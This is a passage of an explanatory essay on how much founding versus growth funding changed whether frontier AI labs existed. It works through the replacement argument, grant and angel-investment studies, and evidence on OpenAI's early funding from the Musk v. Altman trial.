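# Founding money and growth money: when funding an AI lab changes whether it exists

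## What is the difference between money that starts a lab and money that enlarges one?

Founding money is early funding that may decide whether or when an AI lab comes into existence. Growth money is later funding that changes how large an existing lab becomes or how fast it grows. The difference matters to backers of frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the best current level of ability. These backers often hear that their money changed nothing, because another investor would have supplied it.

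Suppose an investor plans to put $50 million into each of two AI labs. One is an established company that is selling $1 billion of new shares and already has offers for $3 billion. The other is being started by six researchers who have just resigned from their jobs and have no product and no other backer. If the investor withdraws from both, the company will still raise its $1 billion from other investors, but the researchers may be unable to start their lab.

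The counterfactual effect of an act is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. That difference is close to nothing for the company, even though it spent the investor's money, but for the researchers it could be the existence of a whole lab. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the investor had declined, so any claim about a counterfactual effect rests on indirect evidence, mainly about who else was ready to provide the money at the time.

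### Three labs and their money

Most of the dispute about founding money concerns three labs. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, with a first investment in the low millions from backers including Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had made a fortune from Skype, also invested and joined the board before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. Its founding donors, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Reid Hoffman, pledged $1 billion but paid in far less over its early years. Fortune (2020) described its original purpose as a kind of counterweight to Google and DeepMind. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first large funding round, of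 $124 million, which Dubach's *Two Anthropics* dates to May 2021.

A start-up usually raises money in rounds. In each round it creates new shares and sells them at a price that a lead investor negotiates before others join. A small seed round often comes first, then a larger Series A, then Series B and so on. The share price implies a valuation for the whole company. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The $65 billion therefore bought the equivalent of just under 7% of the company. When offers exceed the shares on sale, the round is oversubscribed, and the company can turn investors away or sell each one fewer shares than it asked for.

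A frontier lab needs such sums mainly for chips and people. Training a leading model keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months, and the lab must buy them or rent them in someone else's data centre. Few researchers know how to run such a project, and rival labs bid for them. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, and it named infrastructure, operating costs and hiring or keeping staff as possible uses for the proceeds. The filing put its compute and infrastructure expense at $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate, the company's whole Series A of 2021 would pay for about two and a half days of compute and infrastructure.

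An established lab may be able to replace an investor's growth money with its own revenue as well as with money from other investors. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 against $5.6 billion in computing costs, and that its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash over the half-year. A lab in its first months has no sales, so its founders can turn only to other investors.

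Anthropic had spent little of its growth money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Another $50 million would have added about 0.04% to that balance. Growth money still matters a good deal in total. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, and Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic will need several times what it holds to pay for this, but it does not depend on any one investor for the money.

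Much of this reflects a hot market, in which investors offer promising companies more money than they will accept and valuations can jump between rounds. Gimlet Labs, a start-up that works on running trained AI models, raised $300 million at a valuation of about $3 billion, 16 times its previous one, according to The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy*.

Investors in a hot market do not always prefer older companies. Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, describes a new company whose founders' record at Google DeepMind was enough to open talks with two large venture firms. About six weeks later, Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*, reported that OpenAI, one of the world's best-known AI companies, had fallen short of its fundraising aims. Founding money can therefore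 be easier to replace than growth money. The two terms describe when money arrives and what it could change, not whether another investor was ready to provide it, which has to be checked in each case.

### The replacement argument

The replacement argument is the claim that funding a lab has little effect because someone else would have supplied the same money. People also call it the fungibility argument, since one investor's dollar does the same work as another's. Stated with its premises in the open, it runs as follows:

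1. The lab has settled on a sum to raise, and will seek it elsewhere if this investor declines.
2. Other investors have the money and want to put it into this lab.
3. They would pay soon enough, and on similar enough terms, for the lab's plans to stay the same.
4. The investor brings nothing of importance besides the money.

If all four hold, the investor's decision affects who owns some shares but changes almost nothing about the lab. This reasoning is common and often correct. Someone who decides not to buy a share in a large listed company does not shrink that company, because another buyer takes the share at nearly the same price. The argument extends this reasoning to private companies, where there are fewer buyers and the sums are larger.

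The cheque to the oversubscribed company fits the premises well. Investors have offered $3 billion for $1 billion of shares, the other investors can pay the same week, and a holder of $50 million in shares will have little say in how the company behaves. Premise 1 is the weakest, because a company that sees strong demand may sell more shares than it had planned, and then each additional offer helps to enlarge the round. Even so, one offer among many accounts for little of the increase.

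For the cheque to the six researchers, premise 2 is doubtful because no other backer has appeared. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, since the researchers may have stopped searching once the investor agreed, and other investors may never have heard of them. The view that prominent founders can always raise money is strongest here, because a team with a strong enough reputation may have had other potential backers it never needed to approach. Premise 3 is doubtful even if another backer exists, because a team without salaries cannot wait long, and its members will have offers from established labs. Premise 4 is also doubtful this early. A first backer whom researchers respect can help a new lab recruit, and later investors may take that backer's involvement as a sign that someone competent has looked at the plan.

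The cheques also differ in how much is lost if no one else pays, which the premises leave out. Suppose that in both cases there is a 90% chance that someone else would have paid. In the other 10% of cases, the established company raises $950 million instead of the $1 billion it wanted, so the expected loss is 0.5% of the round. The researchers, in those cases, have no lab. If that lab would have grown to the size of Anthropic, a 10% chance of preventing it is a very large expected effect. "Someone else would probably have paid" therefore supports "the money had little effect" only when little would be lost if no one else did, which is true of the company but not of the researchers.

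None of this shows that any real founding cheque was decisive, meaning that the lab would not have existed without it. The 90% is invented, and the true figure for a given lab might be 99% or 30%. The best evidence is in the histories of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, though it may not settle the question. The size of a cheque's effect also doesn't show whether the effect is good or bad. One more lab might push its rivals to hurry, or it might give them an example of caution to follow.

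### Replacement as a reason to invest

People mostly use the argument that the money would have come anyway to defend investors against criticism. Tallinn has used it as a reason to invest. He believes that advanced AI threatens humanity, and he told Semafor that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". The idea is that a lab with plenty of offers will fill its round whatever he does, so if he takes part of it, an indifferent investor gets less and the lab has the same budget but a shareholder who is more worried about the risks. In 2024 he told the physicist Steve Hsu, on Hsu's podcast, that he also wanted a voice inside the companies, and that his main constraint was to avoid accelerating them, so he kept his investments small.

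The displacement argument requires premise 2 to be true and premise 4 to be false. If no other investors are waiting, there is no indifferent money to displace, and the cheque adds to the lab's budget. The investor's identity must also matter, or replacing one shareholder with another achieves nothing. Tallinn's rule about staying small fits rather awkwardly with full confidence in the waiting investors, because if they would fill any gap, a large cheque would speed up a lab no more than a small one. The rule makes better sense as insurance in case they would not fill it.

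Anthropic was a test of the approach at the founding stage. Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI, and he later led the Series A. A lead investor need not supply most of the money, so this does not flatly contradict his account of himself as a small investor. He told Semafor that he welcomed a lab focused on safety but also thought "this is proliferation", because a new competitor might speed up development. An investor who is only displacing others has no special reason to worry about that, since the competitor will exist anyway. The worry matters to the decision to invest if there is some chance that the money, or the example it sets, helps create the competitor.

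The influence that was supposed to justify the plan has also been hard to keep. Tallinn passed up a seat on Anthropic's board and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he trusted. By 2023 he was saying that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that the labs he had funded had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, though he still thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than its rivals. When he returned to the podcast in 2026, Hsu asked whether he had played a part in Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its powerful Mythos model. Tallinn said that he had not done so directly, and that each stakeholder had less and less voice as the company grew. If that is typical, investors who want a say have more reason to invest early, when they can also be least sure that anyone else would have funded the lab.

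Tallinn did not invest in OpenAI, although Fortune counted him among its early backers. Semafor, which interviewed him, reports that he offered to support the lab's safety research but ultimately contributed nothing.

### Existence, timing and kind

People arguing about whether early money "made a difference" often confuse three questions: whether the lab would have existed without it, whether it would have started later, and whether it would have been a different kind of organisation. Someone who thinks the lab would have existed anyway can still think the money mattered a great deal.

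Founding money can affect when a lab starts even if it doesn't decide whether the lab exists. If the six researchers lost their investor and found another after nine months, the lab would start nine months later than it would have with the original cheque, and two of the six might have taken jobs at a rival by then. The effect of the delay depends on the rest of the field. In a slow year, the lab might catch up within a few rounds of funding. If the delay makes it miss the moment when large investors first take an interest, it may never catch up.

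The kind of organisation a lab becomes depends on who funds it and what they ask in return. OpenAI's founding donors received no shares. A venture fund putting in the same amount would have wanted a return, so the result would have been a different organisation with different obligations. Votes and board seats matter too, since two investors can offer a lab equal amounts on terms that leave its founders with very different degrees of control.

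DeepMind's later history shows that funding can be meant to change what kind of lab exists without deciding whether it exists. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards taking DeepMind out of Google and making it independent again. The lab already existed and had a rich owner, so it didn't need founding money in the usual sense. The pledge would have changed who controlled the lab and whose interests it served. Lawyers and bankers worked on the separation for three years, but Google kept the company.

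## When would another investor have supplied the money?

Money can change a lab in three ways. It can decide whether the lab exists, it can bring the launch forward, or it can leave the lab with more to spend. The expected effect of a contribution is the sum of three terms:

- **Existence:** the change in the probability that the lab exists × the effect of its existence
- **Delay:** the expected delay in launch without the contribution × the effect of each month's delay
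- **Spending:** the dollars that nobody replaces × the effect of each dollar

The delay term covers only cases in which the lab would have started anyway, and the spending term excludes money that is only delayed, so nothing is counted twice. The three terms can measure the effect in any unit, as long as they all use the same one. A convenient unit is the number of days by which the contribution brings forward the frontier, meaning the best AI models anyone has.

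A lab's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened if it had never opened. Without the lab, its founders would have worked elsewhere, quite possibly at another AI lab, and some of the money it later raised would have gone to its competitors. Its effect may therefore be much smaller than its total output.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. An investor puts $500 million into an established frontier lab that spends $10 billion a year. The lab will exist without this investment, and in a hot market others can supply the money almost at once, so the existence and delay terms are close to zero. If other investors would replace 95% of the money, this investor adds only $25 million, or 0.25% of the lab's annual budget. If progress follows spending, that is worth about one day of progress.

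Another investor puts $50 million into a new lab, and there is a 10% chance that the lab would not exist without this money. The lab's existence would bring the frontier forward by four months, so the expected effect of the founding cheque is about 12 days. That is about 13 times the expected effect of the growth cheque for a tenth of the money, or over 100 times as much per dollar.

The other two terms add a little. Suppose the founders would have needed two more months to find a new backer in the other 90% of cases, and each month they lose delays the frontier by one day. Suppose also that 5% of the $50 million would never be replaced, and that a dollar does as much in the new lab as in the old one.

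| Term | Growth cheque of $500 million | Founding cheque of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 0 | 10% × 4 months = 12 days |
| Delay | 0 | 90% × 2 months × 1 day = 1.8 days |
| Spending | $25 million = 0.9 days | $2.5 million = 0.1 days |
| Total | 0.9 days | about 14 days |

If the 10% is changed to zero, someone else would certainly have funded the new lab, so the existence term is zero even if the lab moved the frontier by four years instead of four months. Knock-on effects, such as rivals hurrying to catch up, make the lab's existence matter more, but an investor has no share in that effect if the lab would have existed anyway. Showing that a lab transformed its field therefore doesn't show how much difference its first backers made. In the example, the founding cheque still has an effect of about two days, because the replacement money would have come later. If the replacement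 would also have come at once, the founding cheque has exactly the same effect per dollar as the growth cheque.

The opposite mistake is to treat a small chance of being decisive as zero. In the example, the existence term alone matches the growth cheque, dollar for dollar, once that chance reaches about 1 in 1,300. Treating the two cheques alike therefore requires being more than 99.9% sure that another backer would have appeared. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the lab moved the frontier by four months. For a lab that moved it by only four days, the threshold chance would be about 2%. Published estimates of how many months real labs gained or lost for the field are also uncertain.

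The assumption that progress follows spending probably overstates what growth money achieves. A large lab buys its most useful chips and hires its most useful people first, so its last $25 million should achieve less than its average $25 million. A lab with a large cash balance may also not spend the new money for years. The exception is a lab that needs one more large sum to pay for a particular training run, because the run may not happen without growth money.

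### What makes founding money hard to replace

A new lab often needs a minimum sum before it can do anything useful, since half a training run doesn't produce half a model. If it needs $50 million and can find only $40 million, its founders may give up. Research on grants gives some support to the idea of a minimum. In *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants*, Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2022) found that grants averaging €1.6 million greatly benefited small European firms. In an earlier version, they found no benefit from grants of €50,000, which they thought were probably too small and came too early in a project's life.

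Few investors can judge an unusual technical plan, and the founders have to find them. *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation* (Parry, 2025) models the US venture capital market as a search in which entrepreneurs and investors do not meet automatically, and limited access can leave viable projects without money. Even expert investors turn down companies that later succeed. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) recounts that the venture firm Bessemer passed up Google, Intel, Apple, FedEx, eBay and PayPal. All six thrived without Bessemer, which is good evidence for the replacement argument. The evidence is limited, though, because a list of famous successes leaves out any company that never started because every investor refused.

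Investors also hesitate to fund founders who have not yet proved themselves. A working prototype or early results would often reassure them, but the founders need money to produce those. A famous founder may avoid this problem by pointing to earlier work, though a record of good research is weaker evidence that someone can run a company.

Investors may wait for someone else to lead a round. Ten such investors cannot replace a missing lead investor, however much money they have. Venture firms also invest in stages so that they can stop if a company disappoints, which means a first backer has to consider whether anyone will fund the next stage. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use a theoretical model to show that investors who expect later money to be scarce turn to less innovative companies, and they suggest that extremely novel technologies may need a hot market to get through their early period. AI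 labs are particularly exposed to this problem because, even after a successful first model, they need much more money for the next one.

A nonprofit can't offer shares to its early funders, so most investors have no reason to take part, and donors may wait for one another to give. Manifund (2026), a platform that funds AI safety and other charitable projects, calls this "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back hoping that others will pay and it can spend its own money on something else. Investors in companies have a reason to act quickly, because someone else may buy the shares if they wait.

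A simple game called the volunteer's dilemma shows how this waiting can leave a project unfunded. Two funders each value a project at twice its cost and must decide, without talking, whether to pay for all of it. Each wants the project to go ahead but would rather the other paid. If both reason in the same way, the stable outcome is for each to pay with a probability of one half, so a quarter of the time neither pays. With ten such funders, each relies more on the others, and 46% of the time nobody pays. Real funders do talk to one another, which should lower these figures a good deal. Even so, a long list of people who could have paid for a nonprofit lab isn't by itself evidence that one of them would have.

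Manifund's own example concerns delay. In August 2023 its grant-makers gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside AI models as they train. A larger grant of $455,000, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, followed that autumn. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, said that the early money let the group "start months earlier than we otherwise would have." He was praising a donor, but he was also well placed to know what other funding was available. His statement supports a delay of some months, but leaves open whether Timaeus would have existed without the early grant, since a larger funder arrived soon afterward.

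Manifund also calculates that Timaeus's 2023 backers would have made 53 times their money if it had been a company. This measures how well they picked. They would have earned the same return even if another investor had been ready to supply the money a day later, in which case their funding would have changed almost nothing.

One reader of Manifund's post recalled a grant-maker admitting they were less likely to fund a project if Coefficient Giving, a much larger funder, seemed likely to fund it. The same reader proposed that when a large funder backs a project, it should use part of its grant to repay whoever funded the project first. Small funders would then have a reason to fund projects early even when others were likely to support them. More small funders would be ready to provide early money, so it would be easier to replace.

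### Research grants on either side of the line

Nobody can observe how a funded lab would have fared without the money, but researchers can compare many small firms that only just received money with firms that only just missed it. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. If officials rank ten applicants and can fund two, the second and third are probably much alike. If other money were always available, the firms just below the cutoff would find it and do as well as those just above.

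*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used this method to study small firms that applied to the US Department of Energy for research grants. Winners of a first grant of about $150,000 had nine months to show that an idea could work, and could then apply for a second grant of $1 million. Officials ranked the firms in each competition without knowing where the cutoff would fall, because a separate office set the number of awards. The first grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), reports a rise of nine percentage points, from 10% to 19%. The US National Academies quote the same nine-point rise from the published version.

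Out of every 100 firms near the line, about ten would have raised venture capital without the grant, and another nine raised it because of the grant. The other 81 did not raise it even with the grant. The grant decided whether those nine raised venture capital, but it is less clear whether it also decided their survival. Howell found no robust effect on survival in the 2014 version, although she later listed survival among the benefits in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research. The nine points are close to the 10% in the worked example only by coincidence.

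Howell also concluded that the grant helped because firms used the money to build prototypes, which persuaded investors. Her evidence was against another explanation, that investors took the grant as a mark of quality. The officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, and nearly all of the 30 or so venture capitalists she interviewed gave the award no weight as a signal. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, won a first grant in May 2011, used it to test its equipment, and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. In cases like this, private money was available later but could not have replaced the grant, because investors first wanted to see what the grant paid for.

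The grant's effect was larger where other money should have been harder to find. It was 13.6 points for firms under ten years old and 4.7 for older ones. It was also 5.3 points smaller when there were one standard deviation more venture deals in the two years after the award. Howell treats these patterns over time as correlations, since other economic conditions could explain them. But the grant helped more in cities with a lot of venture investment, which she calls a puzzle because she had expected firms there to find replacements more easily.

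The second grant, of $1 million, had no clear effect on later venture funding. This doesn't show that growth money is replaceable, because the firms that applied were not representative of first-grant winners. Of those winners, 37% never applied for the second grant, including over half of those that raised venture capital within two years and so had found money elsewhere. The firms that did apply may have had weaker projects, on which another $1 million would have made little difference, whoever supplied it.

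In a later study, the same economist added census data to examine the U.S. Department of Energy's grant programmes for energy efficiency, renewable energy and fossil energy (Howell 2019). She found that the first grant raised employment by about 19% and revenue by 15%, while the second had no statistically significant effect on either. For the second grant, she could only compare winners with losers, without adjusting for their ranks. That method should overstate the grant's effect if the better firms won, which makes the lack of a significant effect more convincing.

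Large grants evidently can make a difference when they reach firms with few other options, so the size of the second grant wasn't the problem. In the European study, Santoleri and colleagues examined 14,904 applications and 719 grants from an EU programme between 2014 and 2017. Firms could apply directly for up to €2.5 million without first winning a smaller grant. A grant more than doubled the chance of raising private equity and greatly reduced the chance of failure. The effect was larger for younger and smaller firms and, according to the Public Policy Institute's (2025) summary, in countries where credit was scarcer.

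The EU programme also gave a quality certificate to firms that deserved a grant but missed out because the budget ran short. These firms did no better than others that received nothing. This counts against the idea that a first backer's main contribution is to vouch for a company, though an official certificate may carry less weight than the judgement of an investor whom others respect. Signals of quality may matter more for companies that come out of research. *Public Support and VC Financing in Academic Startups* (2025), a German study, found that public support helped academic start-ups obtain venture capital more than it helped other start-ups.

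Some programmes appear to have changed nothing. Santoleri and colleagues cite a Chinese programme that did not affect survival, patents or venture funding, and one in northern Italy that had no average effect on investment. In her summary for NBER, Howell reports that US research grants seem to have displaced private money at larger firms that had won many awards. She and four colleagues also studied US state tax credits for angel investors, wealthy people who put their own money into young companies. The credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18% but did not produce more high-tech firms or jobs, partly because investors often claimed them for deals they would have made anyway, as the replacement argument predicts.

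### Start-ups that angel investors nearly refused

Angel investors often form groups to hear founders pitch and decide which ventures to fund. *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* (Kerr, Lerner and Schoar, 2014) studied two of these groups, Tech Coast Angels in southern California and CommonAngels in Boston. The 2011 version of the paper sets out the method. At Tech Coast Angels, members recorded their interest in a venture before the group decided. The group funded 17% of ventures that interested 15 to 19 members, but 38% of those that interested 20 to 24. A few more interested members could give a deal the support it needed, although ventures on either side of the 20-member mark looked much the same on paper.

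The researchers compared 130 ventures from the two groups that had asked for money between 2001 and 2006. Those that received it were 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to still be operating at the end of 2010. Some of this gap could reflect the angels' skill in choosing ventures, so the researchers also compared all the ventures just above the line with all those just below, whether or not they got the money. Ventures above the line still survived more often and employed more people. But they were no more likely to raise money later, which suggests that angel funding wasn't necessary for further investment in the United States at that time.

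Kerr and colleagues' study also gives a rough measure of how often other investors replaced the angels' money. Ventures with angel funding were about 70 percentage points more likely than rejected ones to receive any venture financing, counting the angels' own money. Since all the funded ventures had financing by definition, this implies that only about 30% of the rejected ones found it elsewhere. The true replacement rate was probably higher, because the study excluded ventures that had withdrawn their requests. The main reason for withdrawing was that a venture capital firm had funded them. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of what angels contribute, but they are the clearest cases of another investor supplying the money.

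The result is limited evidence about founding because the average venture already had 12 employees when it approached the angels. The money therefore affected whether a company survived more than whether it started. Angels also gave advice and introductions, and the study can't separate the value of this help from the value of the money.

Lerner, Schoar and colleagues (2016), in *The Globalization of Angel Investments*, repeated the exercise with 13 angel groups based in 12 countries. Among 578 firms near the funding line, support from angels raised survival over the next 18 months to three years by 14% to 23%, and employment by 40%. This time it also helped firms raise more money later. The researchers suggest that start-ups in the United States have more ways to get their first investment, so missing out on one investor matters less there.

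### Hot markets

A hot market should make founding money easier to replace, since more investors are looking for something to fund. To test what investors do with the extra money, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf followed 12,285 US start-ups that received their first early-stage investment between 1985 and 2004. A start-up first funded in a busy quarter (the 75th percentile for number of deals) had a 35% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20% for one first funded in a quiet quarter (the 25th percentile). But among the companies that reached the stock market, those from busy quarters were worth about $54 million more on the day they listed. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

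The pattern looks more like a willingness to take larger risks on newer ideas than like carelessness, which should have made the successes smaller as well. It was strongest among the most experienced venture firms. A wave of promising inventions could have caused both the flood of money and the riskier bets, so the researchers looked at changes in the supply of money that had little to do with start-ups. Buyout funds, which purchase established companies, raise money from many of the same pension funds and university endowments as venture firms. Venture firms made more investments five to eight quarters after buyout funds had raised a lot of money, and the additional investments were riskier in the same way.

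This supports the view that new labs can find replacement backers more easily in a hot market, including backers with expert knowledge. The same team with the same plan might find only one backer in a quiet year but several in a busy one. The study covers only funded companies, though, so it can't show how many good ones failed to get funding. The finding also suggests that a delay could keep a lab from existing, because if a backer withdraws near the end of a boom, investors may stop taking such risks before the founders find another.

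### Small start-ups and famous founders

The firms in these studies differ from a frontier lab in ways that mostly support the argument that another investor would have supplied the money. Each comparison covers firms close to the line between acceptance and refusal, and a lab with well-known founders may be well above it. Kerr and colleagues set aside the 44 ventures at Tech Coast Angels that had attracted 35 or more members, and a famous research team would have been in that group. Private investors have also been much keener on AI than on energy. Cohen et al. (2026), reviewing US small-business research grants, describe private markets for energy technology as thin, with long development times and high technical uncertainty.

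A founder's reputation can also give investors some of the proof that Howell's firms provided with a prototype. Investors who have read a researcher's papers, or used the products that came out of them, need less proof. This is the best reason to think that prominent founders would have raised the money anyway, and the start-up studies include too few such founders to refute it.

The main reason to doubt that another investor would have supplied the money is the amount needed. Anthropic's $124 million Series A was more than 800 times the size of the energy department's first grant. Few people could lead a round that large for a company without a product, although some new labs now begin with billions. A lab that wants nonprofit status, or that refuses to give investors much control, has even fewer candidates. Fame can also make waiting riskier, because the reputation that attracts a second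 investor also attracts employers, who might end the project by hiring its people before that investor appears.

An estimate should therefore not multiply the chance of being decisive at an ordinary start-up by the effect of an extraordinary lab. Of ten hypothetical new labs, nine have unknown founders, a 30% chance that their first cheque is decisive, and no effect on the frontier. The tenth has famous founders, a 1% chance, and would move the frontier by four months. The average chance is 27% and the average effect is 0.4 months, so multiplying them gives more than three days per cheque. The correct average is about three hours, because the only lab that would move the frontier is also the one most likely to find another backer. For a backer of that lab, though, a 1% chance of being decisive gives an expected effect of 1.2 days from $50 million, about 13 times the effect per dollar of the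 growth cheque.

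## Did the first money decide whether OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic existed?

Any judgment about whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have existed without its first money must rest mainly on that lab's own history. Four questions help in each case. Who else was willing to pay? How long would it have taken to replace the first money? Would the founders have worked together somewhere else? What did the money provide besides time?

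A lawsuit put OpenAI's early finances on record. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, claiming that they had taken his gifts to a charity and built a business with them. Musk v. Altman went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, and the founders testified about who had paid for what. The verdict doesn't help establish who funded OpenAI, because the jury decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late and never considered his allegations, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reports that the judge upheld the verdict and Musk said he would appeal.

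The testimony is useful but slanted. Musk wanted to show how much OpenAI owed him, and an expert witness on his side traced $134 billion of its value to his donations. Altman wanted the jury to see Musk's gifts as a modest share of the total, but also as support that OpenAI needed to survive and that Musk had withdrawn.

### Could OpenAI have opened without Musk?

In June 2015 Altman sent Musk a plan for a lab of seven to ten people, which would start in a spare building belonging to Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that Altman ran. He suggested five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Verge (2026) lists the email among the trial exhibits. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz could each have paid for a lab of that size many times over, and Moskovitz's foundation later gave OpenAI money. But Altman did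 not report any offers of money from the three, and he may not have spoken to any of them.

The lab in this plan would have needed $5 million a year for ten researchers, assuming each cost $500,000. Altman told the jury that he gave $3.75 million when OpenAI started, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). At that rate, his money could have kept a small lab going for about nine months without Musk or anyone else.

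Altman and Brockman intended to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to aim for $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide, according to an OpenAI blog post that Euronews (2026) describes. OpenAI announced in December 2015 that its donors had committed $1 billion. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said it received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, or 13% of the announced sum.

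Musk's promise may have helped the launch even though he never had to honour most of it. Because he had said he would make up any shortfall, other donors had less reason to wait for one another, and researchers thinking of leaving a large company could expect their salaries to last. But the promise also allowed donors to give less, so their early donations are a poor guide to what they would have given without him.

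Musk's name was valuable too. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a 2015 message in which Altman told Musk that his public support would probably help with recruiting even if he had no time to spare. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Altman agreed at the trial that Musk had been one of the country's most respected innovators at the time, while Altman's own attempt to build a company had been only a modest success. He also called Musk a "critical contributor". Altman made these concessions as a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, so they carry more weight than Musk's own account.

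Musk told the jury, "Without me, it would not exist." OpenAI's lawyer had been pressing him to admit that he had given far less than $1 billion. Musk replied that he had contributed his reputation, ideas and other things besides money, then put the sum at $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). In 2023 he had said it was $100 million. His claim covers everything he did as a founder, so it could be true even if another donor would have supplied the $38 million.

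OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk had made no cash donations to OpenAI, because his money passed through Y Combinator and through funds that manage charitable gifts. This mattered to his right to sue, but it doesn't change the counterfactual effect of the money, which reached OpenAI because he gave it.

Musk's $38 million was a larger share of OpenAI's early income than it first appears. Altman testified that Musk supplied 28% of the nonprofit's funding from 2015 to 2020, according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). But OpenAI raised almost $50 million of that funding in 2018, after Musk had stopped his regular donations. Subtracting that amount and Musk's $38 million from the total leaves about $45 million from all other donors in the other four years combined. Musk therefore probably supplied at least 40% of the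 money in the first two years, and possibly well over half. The Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS, describes the nonprofit as "primarily funded by Musk".

The founders had no obvious way to work together elsewhere. Altman was running Y Combinator, Musk Tesla and SpaceX, and Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, was a researcher at Google. If the launch had fallen through, each could have stayed in his job, and a second attempt a year later might not have included Sutskever.

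Altman would probably have opened some kind of lab within a year or so even if Musk had turned him down, but it would have been smaller, with less to offer the researchers who later made OpenAI important. It is much harder to say whether that lab would have reached the frontier. Musk may well have been decisive in that, though perhaps more through his pledge and his name than through the money he paid.

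### Who replaced Musk's donations?

The evidence is better on whether other donors could replace Musk once OpenAI existed. In 2017 OpenAI's software beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. Altman testified that this convinced the founders they needed much more money for computing power. They discussed a for-profit company, but Musk wanted control and a majority of the shares, and the others refused. Altman said Musk then cut off his donations of $5 million a quarter. Musk said he had lost confidence in the others. The Associated Press dates his $38 million in donations to between December 2015 and May 2017, which would mean the donations stopped before the talks over control that August and September. Musk also paid rent on OpenAI's main office, possibly until 2020. He put the rent at $3 million a year in testimony reported in The Verge's *After I received these reassurances* (2026).

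OpenAI set out to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). Altman said it was running "on a shoestring". The major donors included foundations belonging to Hoffman and Moskovitz, Amazon's cloud business, and Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. Gabe Newell, head of the games company Valve, gave $20,008,279, according to a list of undisputed facts quoted in PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018*.

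Musk's regular donations had come to $20 million a year, and Newell alone made up for them in 2018. All the donors together gave about two and a half times that amount, but this was only half of what OpenAI wanted that year and very little compared with the $1 billion announced at the launch. OpenAI could not find donors to replace the money Musk had promised, though it could replace his regular donations within about a year.

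OpenAI sounded much calmer about Musk's departure at the time than Altman did in court. On 20 February 2018 OpenAI (2018) welcomed several new donors, said that Hoffman was giving significantly more, and described this as broadening its base of funders. It also said that Musk was leaving the board but would continue to donate. Eight years later Altman told the jury, "We were left for dead." OpenAI had a reason to sound secure in 2018 because it was looking for donors, and Altman, as a defendant, had a reason to make Musk's departure sound cruel. Altman also said that the departure had partly improved morale, because Musk had demoralised some of the researchers.

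Counting willing backers can also be misleading. The announcement named Tallinn as one of its new donors, but Semafor later reported that he contributed nothing.

How easily donors stepped in during 2018 is evidence about growth money, not founding money, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could have replaced Musk in 2015. By 2018 OpenAI had a staff and a well-publicised success at Dota 2, a game that Newell's company makes, and Musk had paid for much of the work. Like the energy firms with prototypes in Howell's research, it had something to show later funders.

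### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

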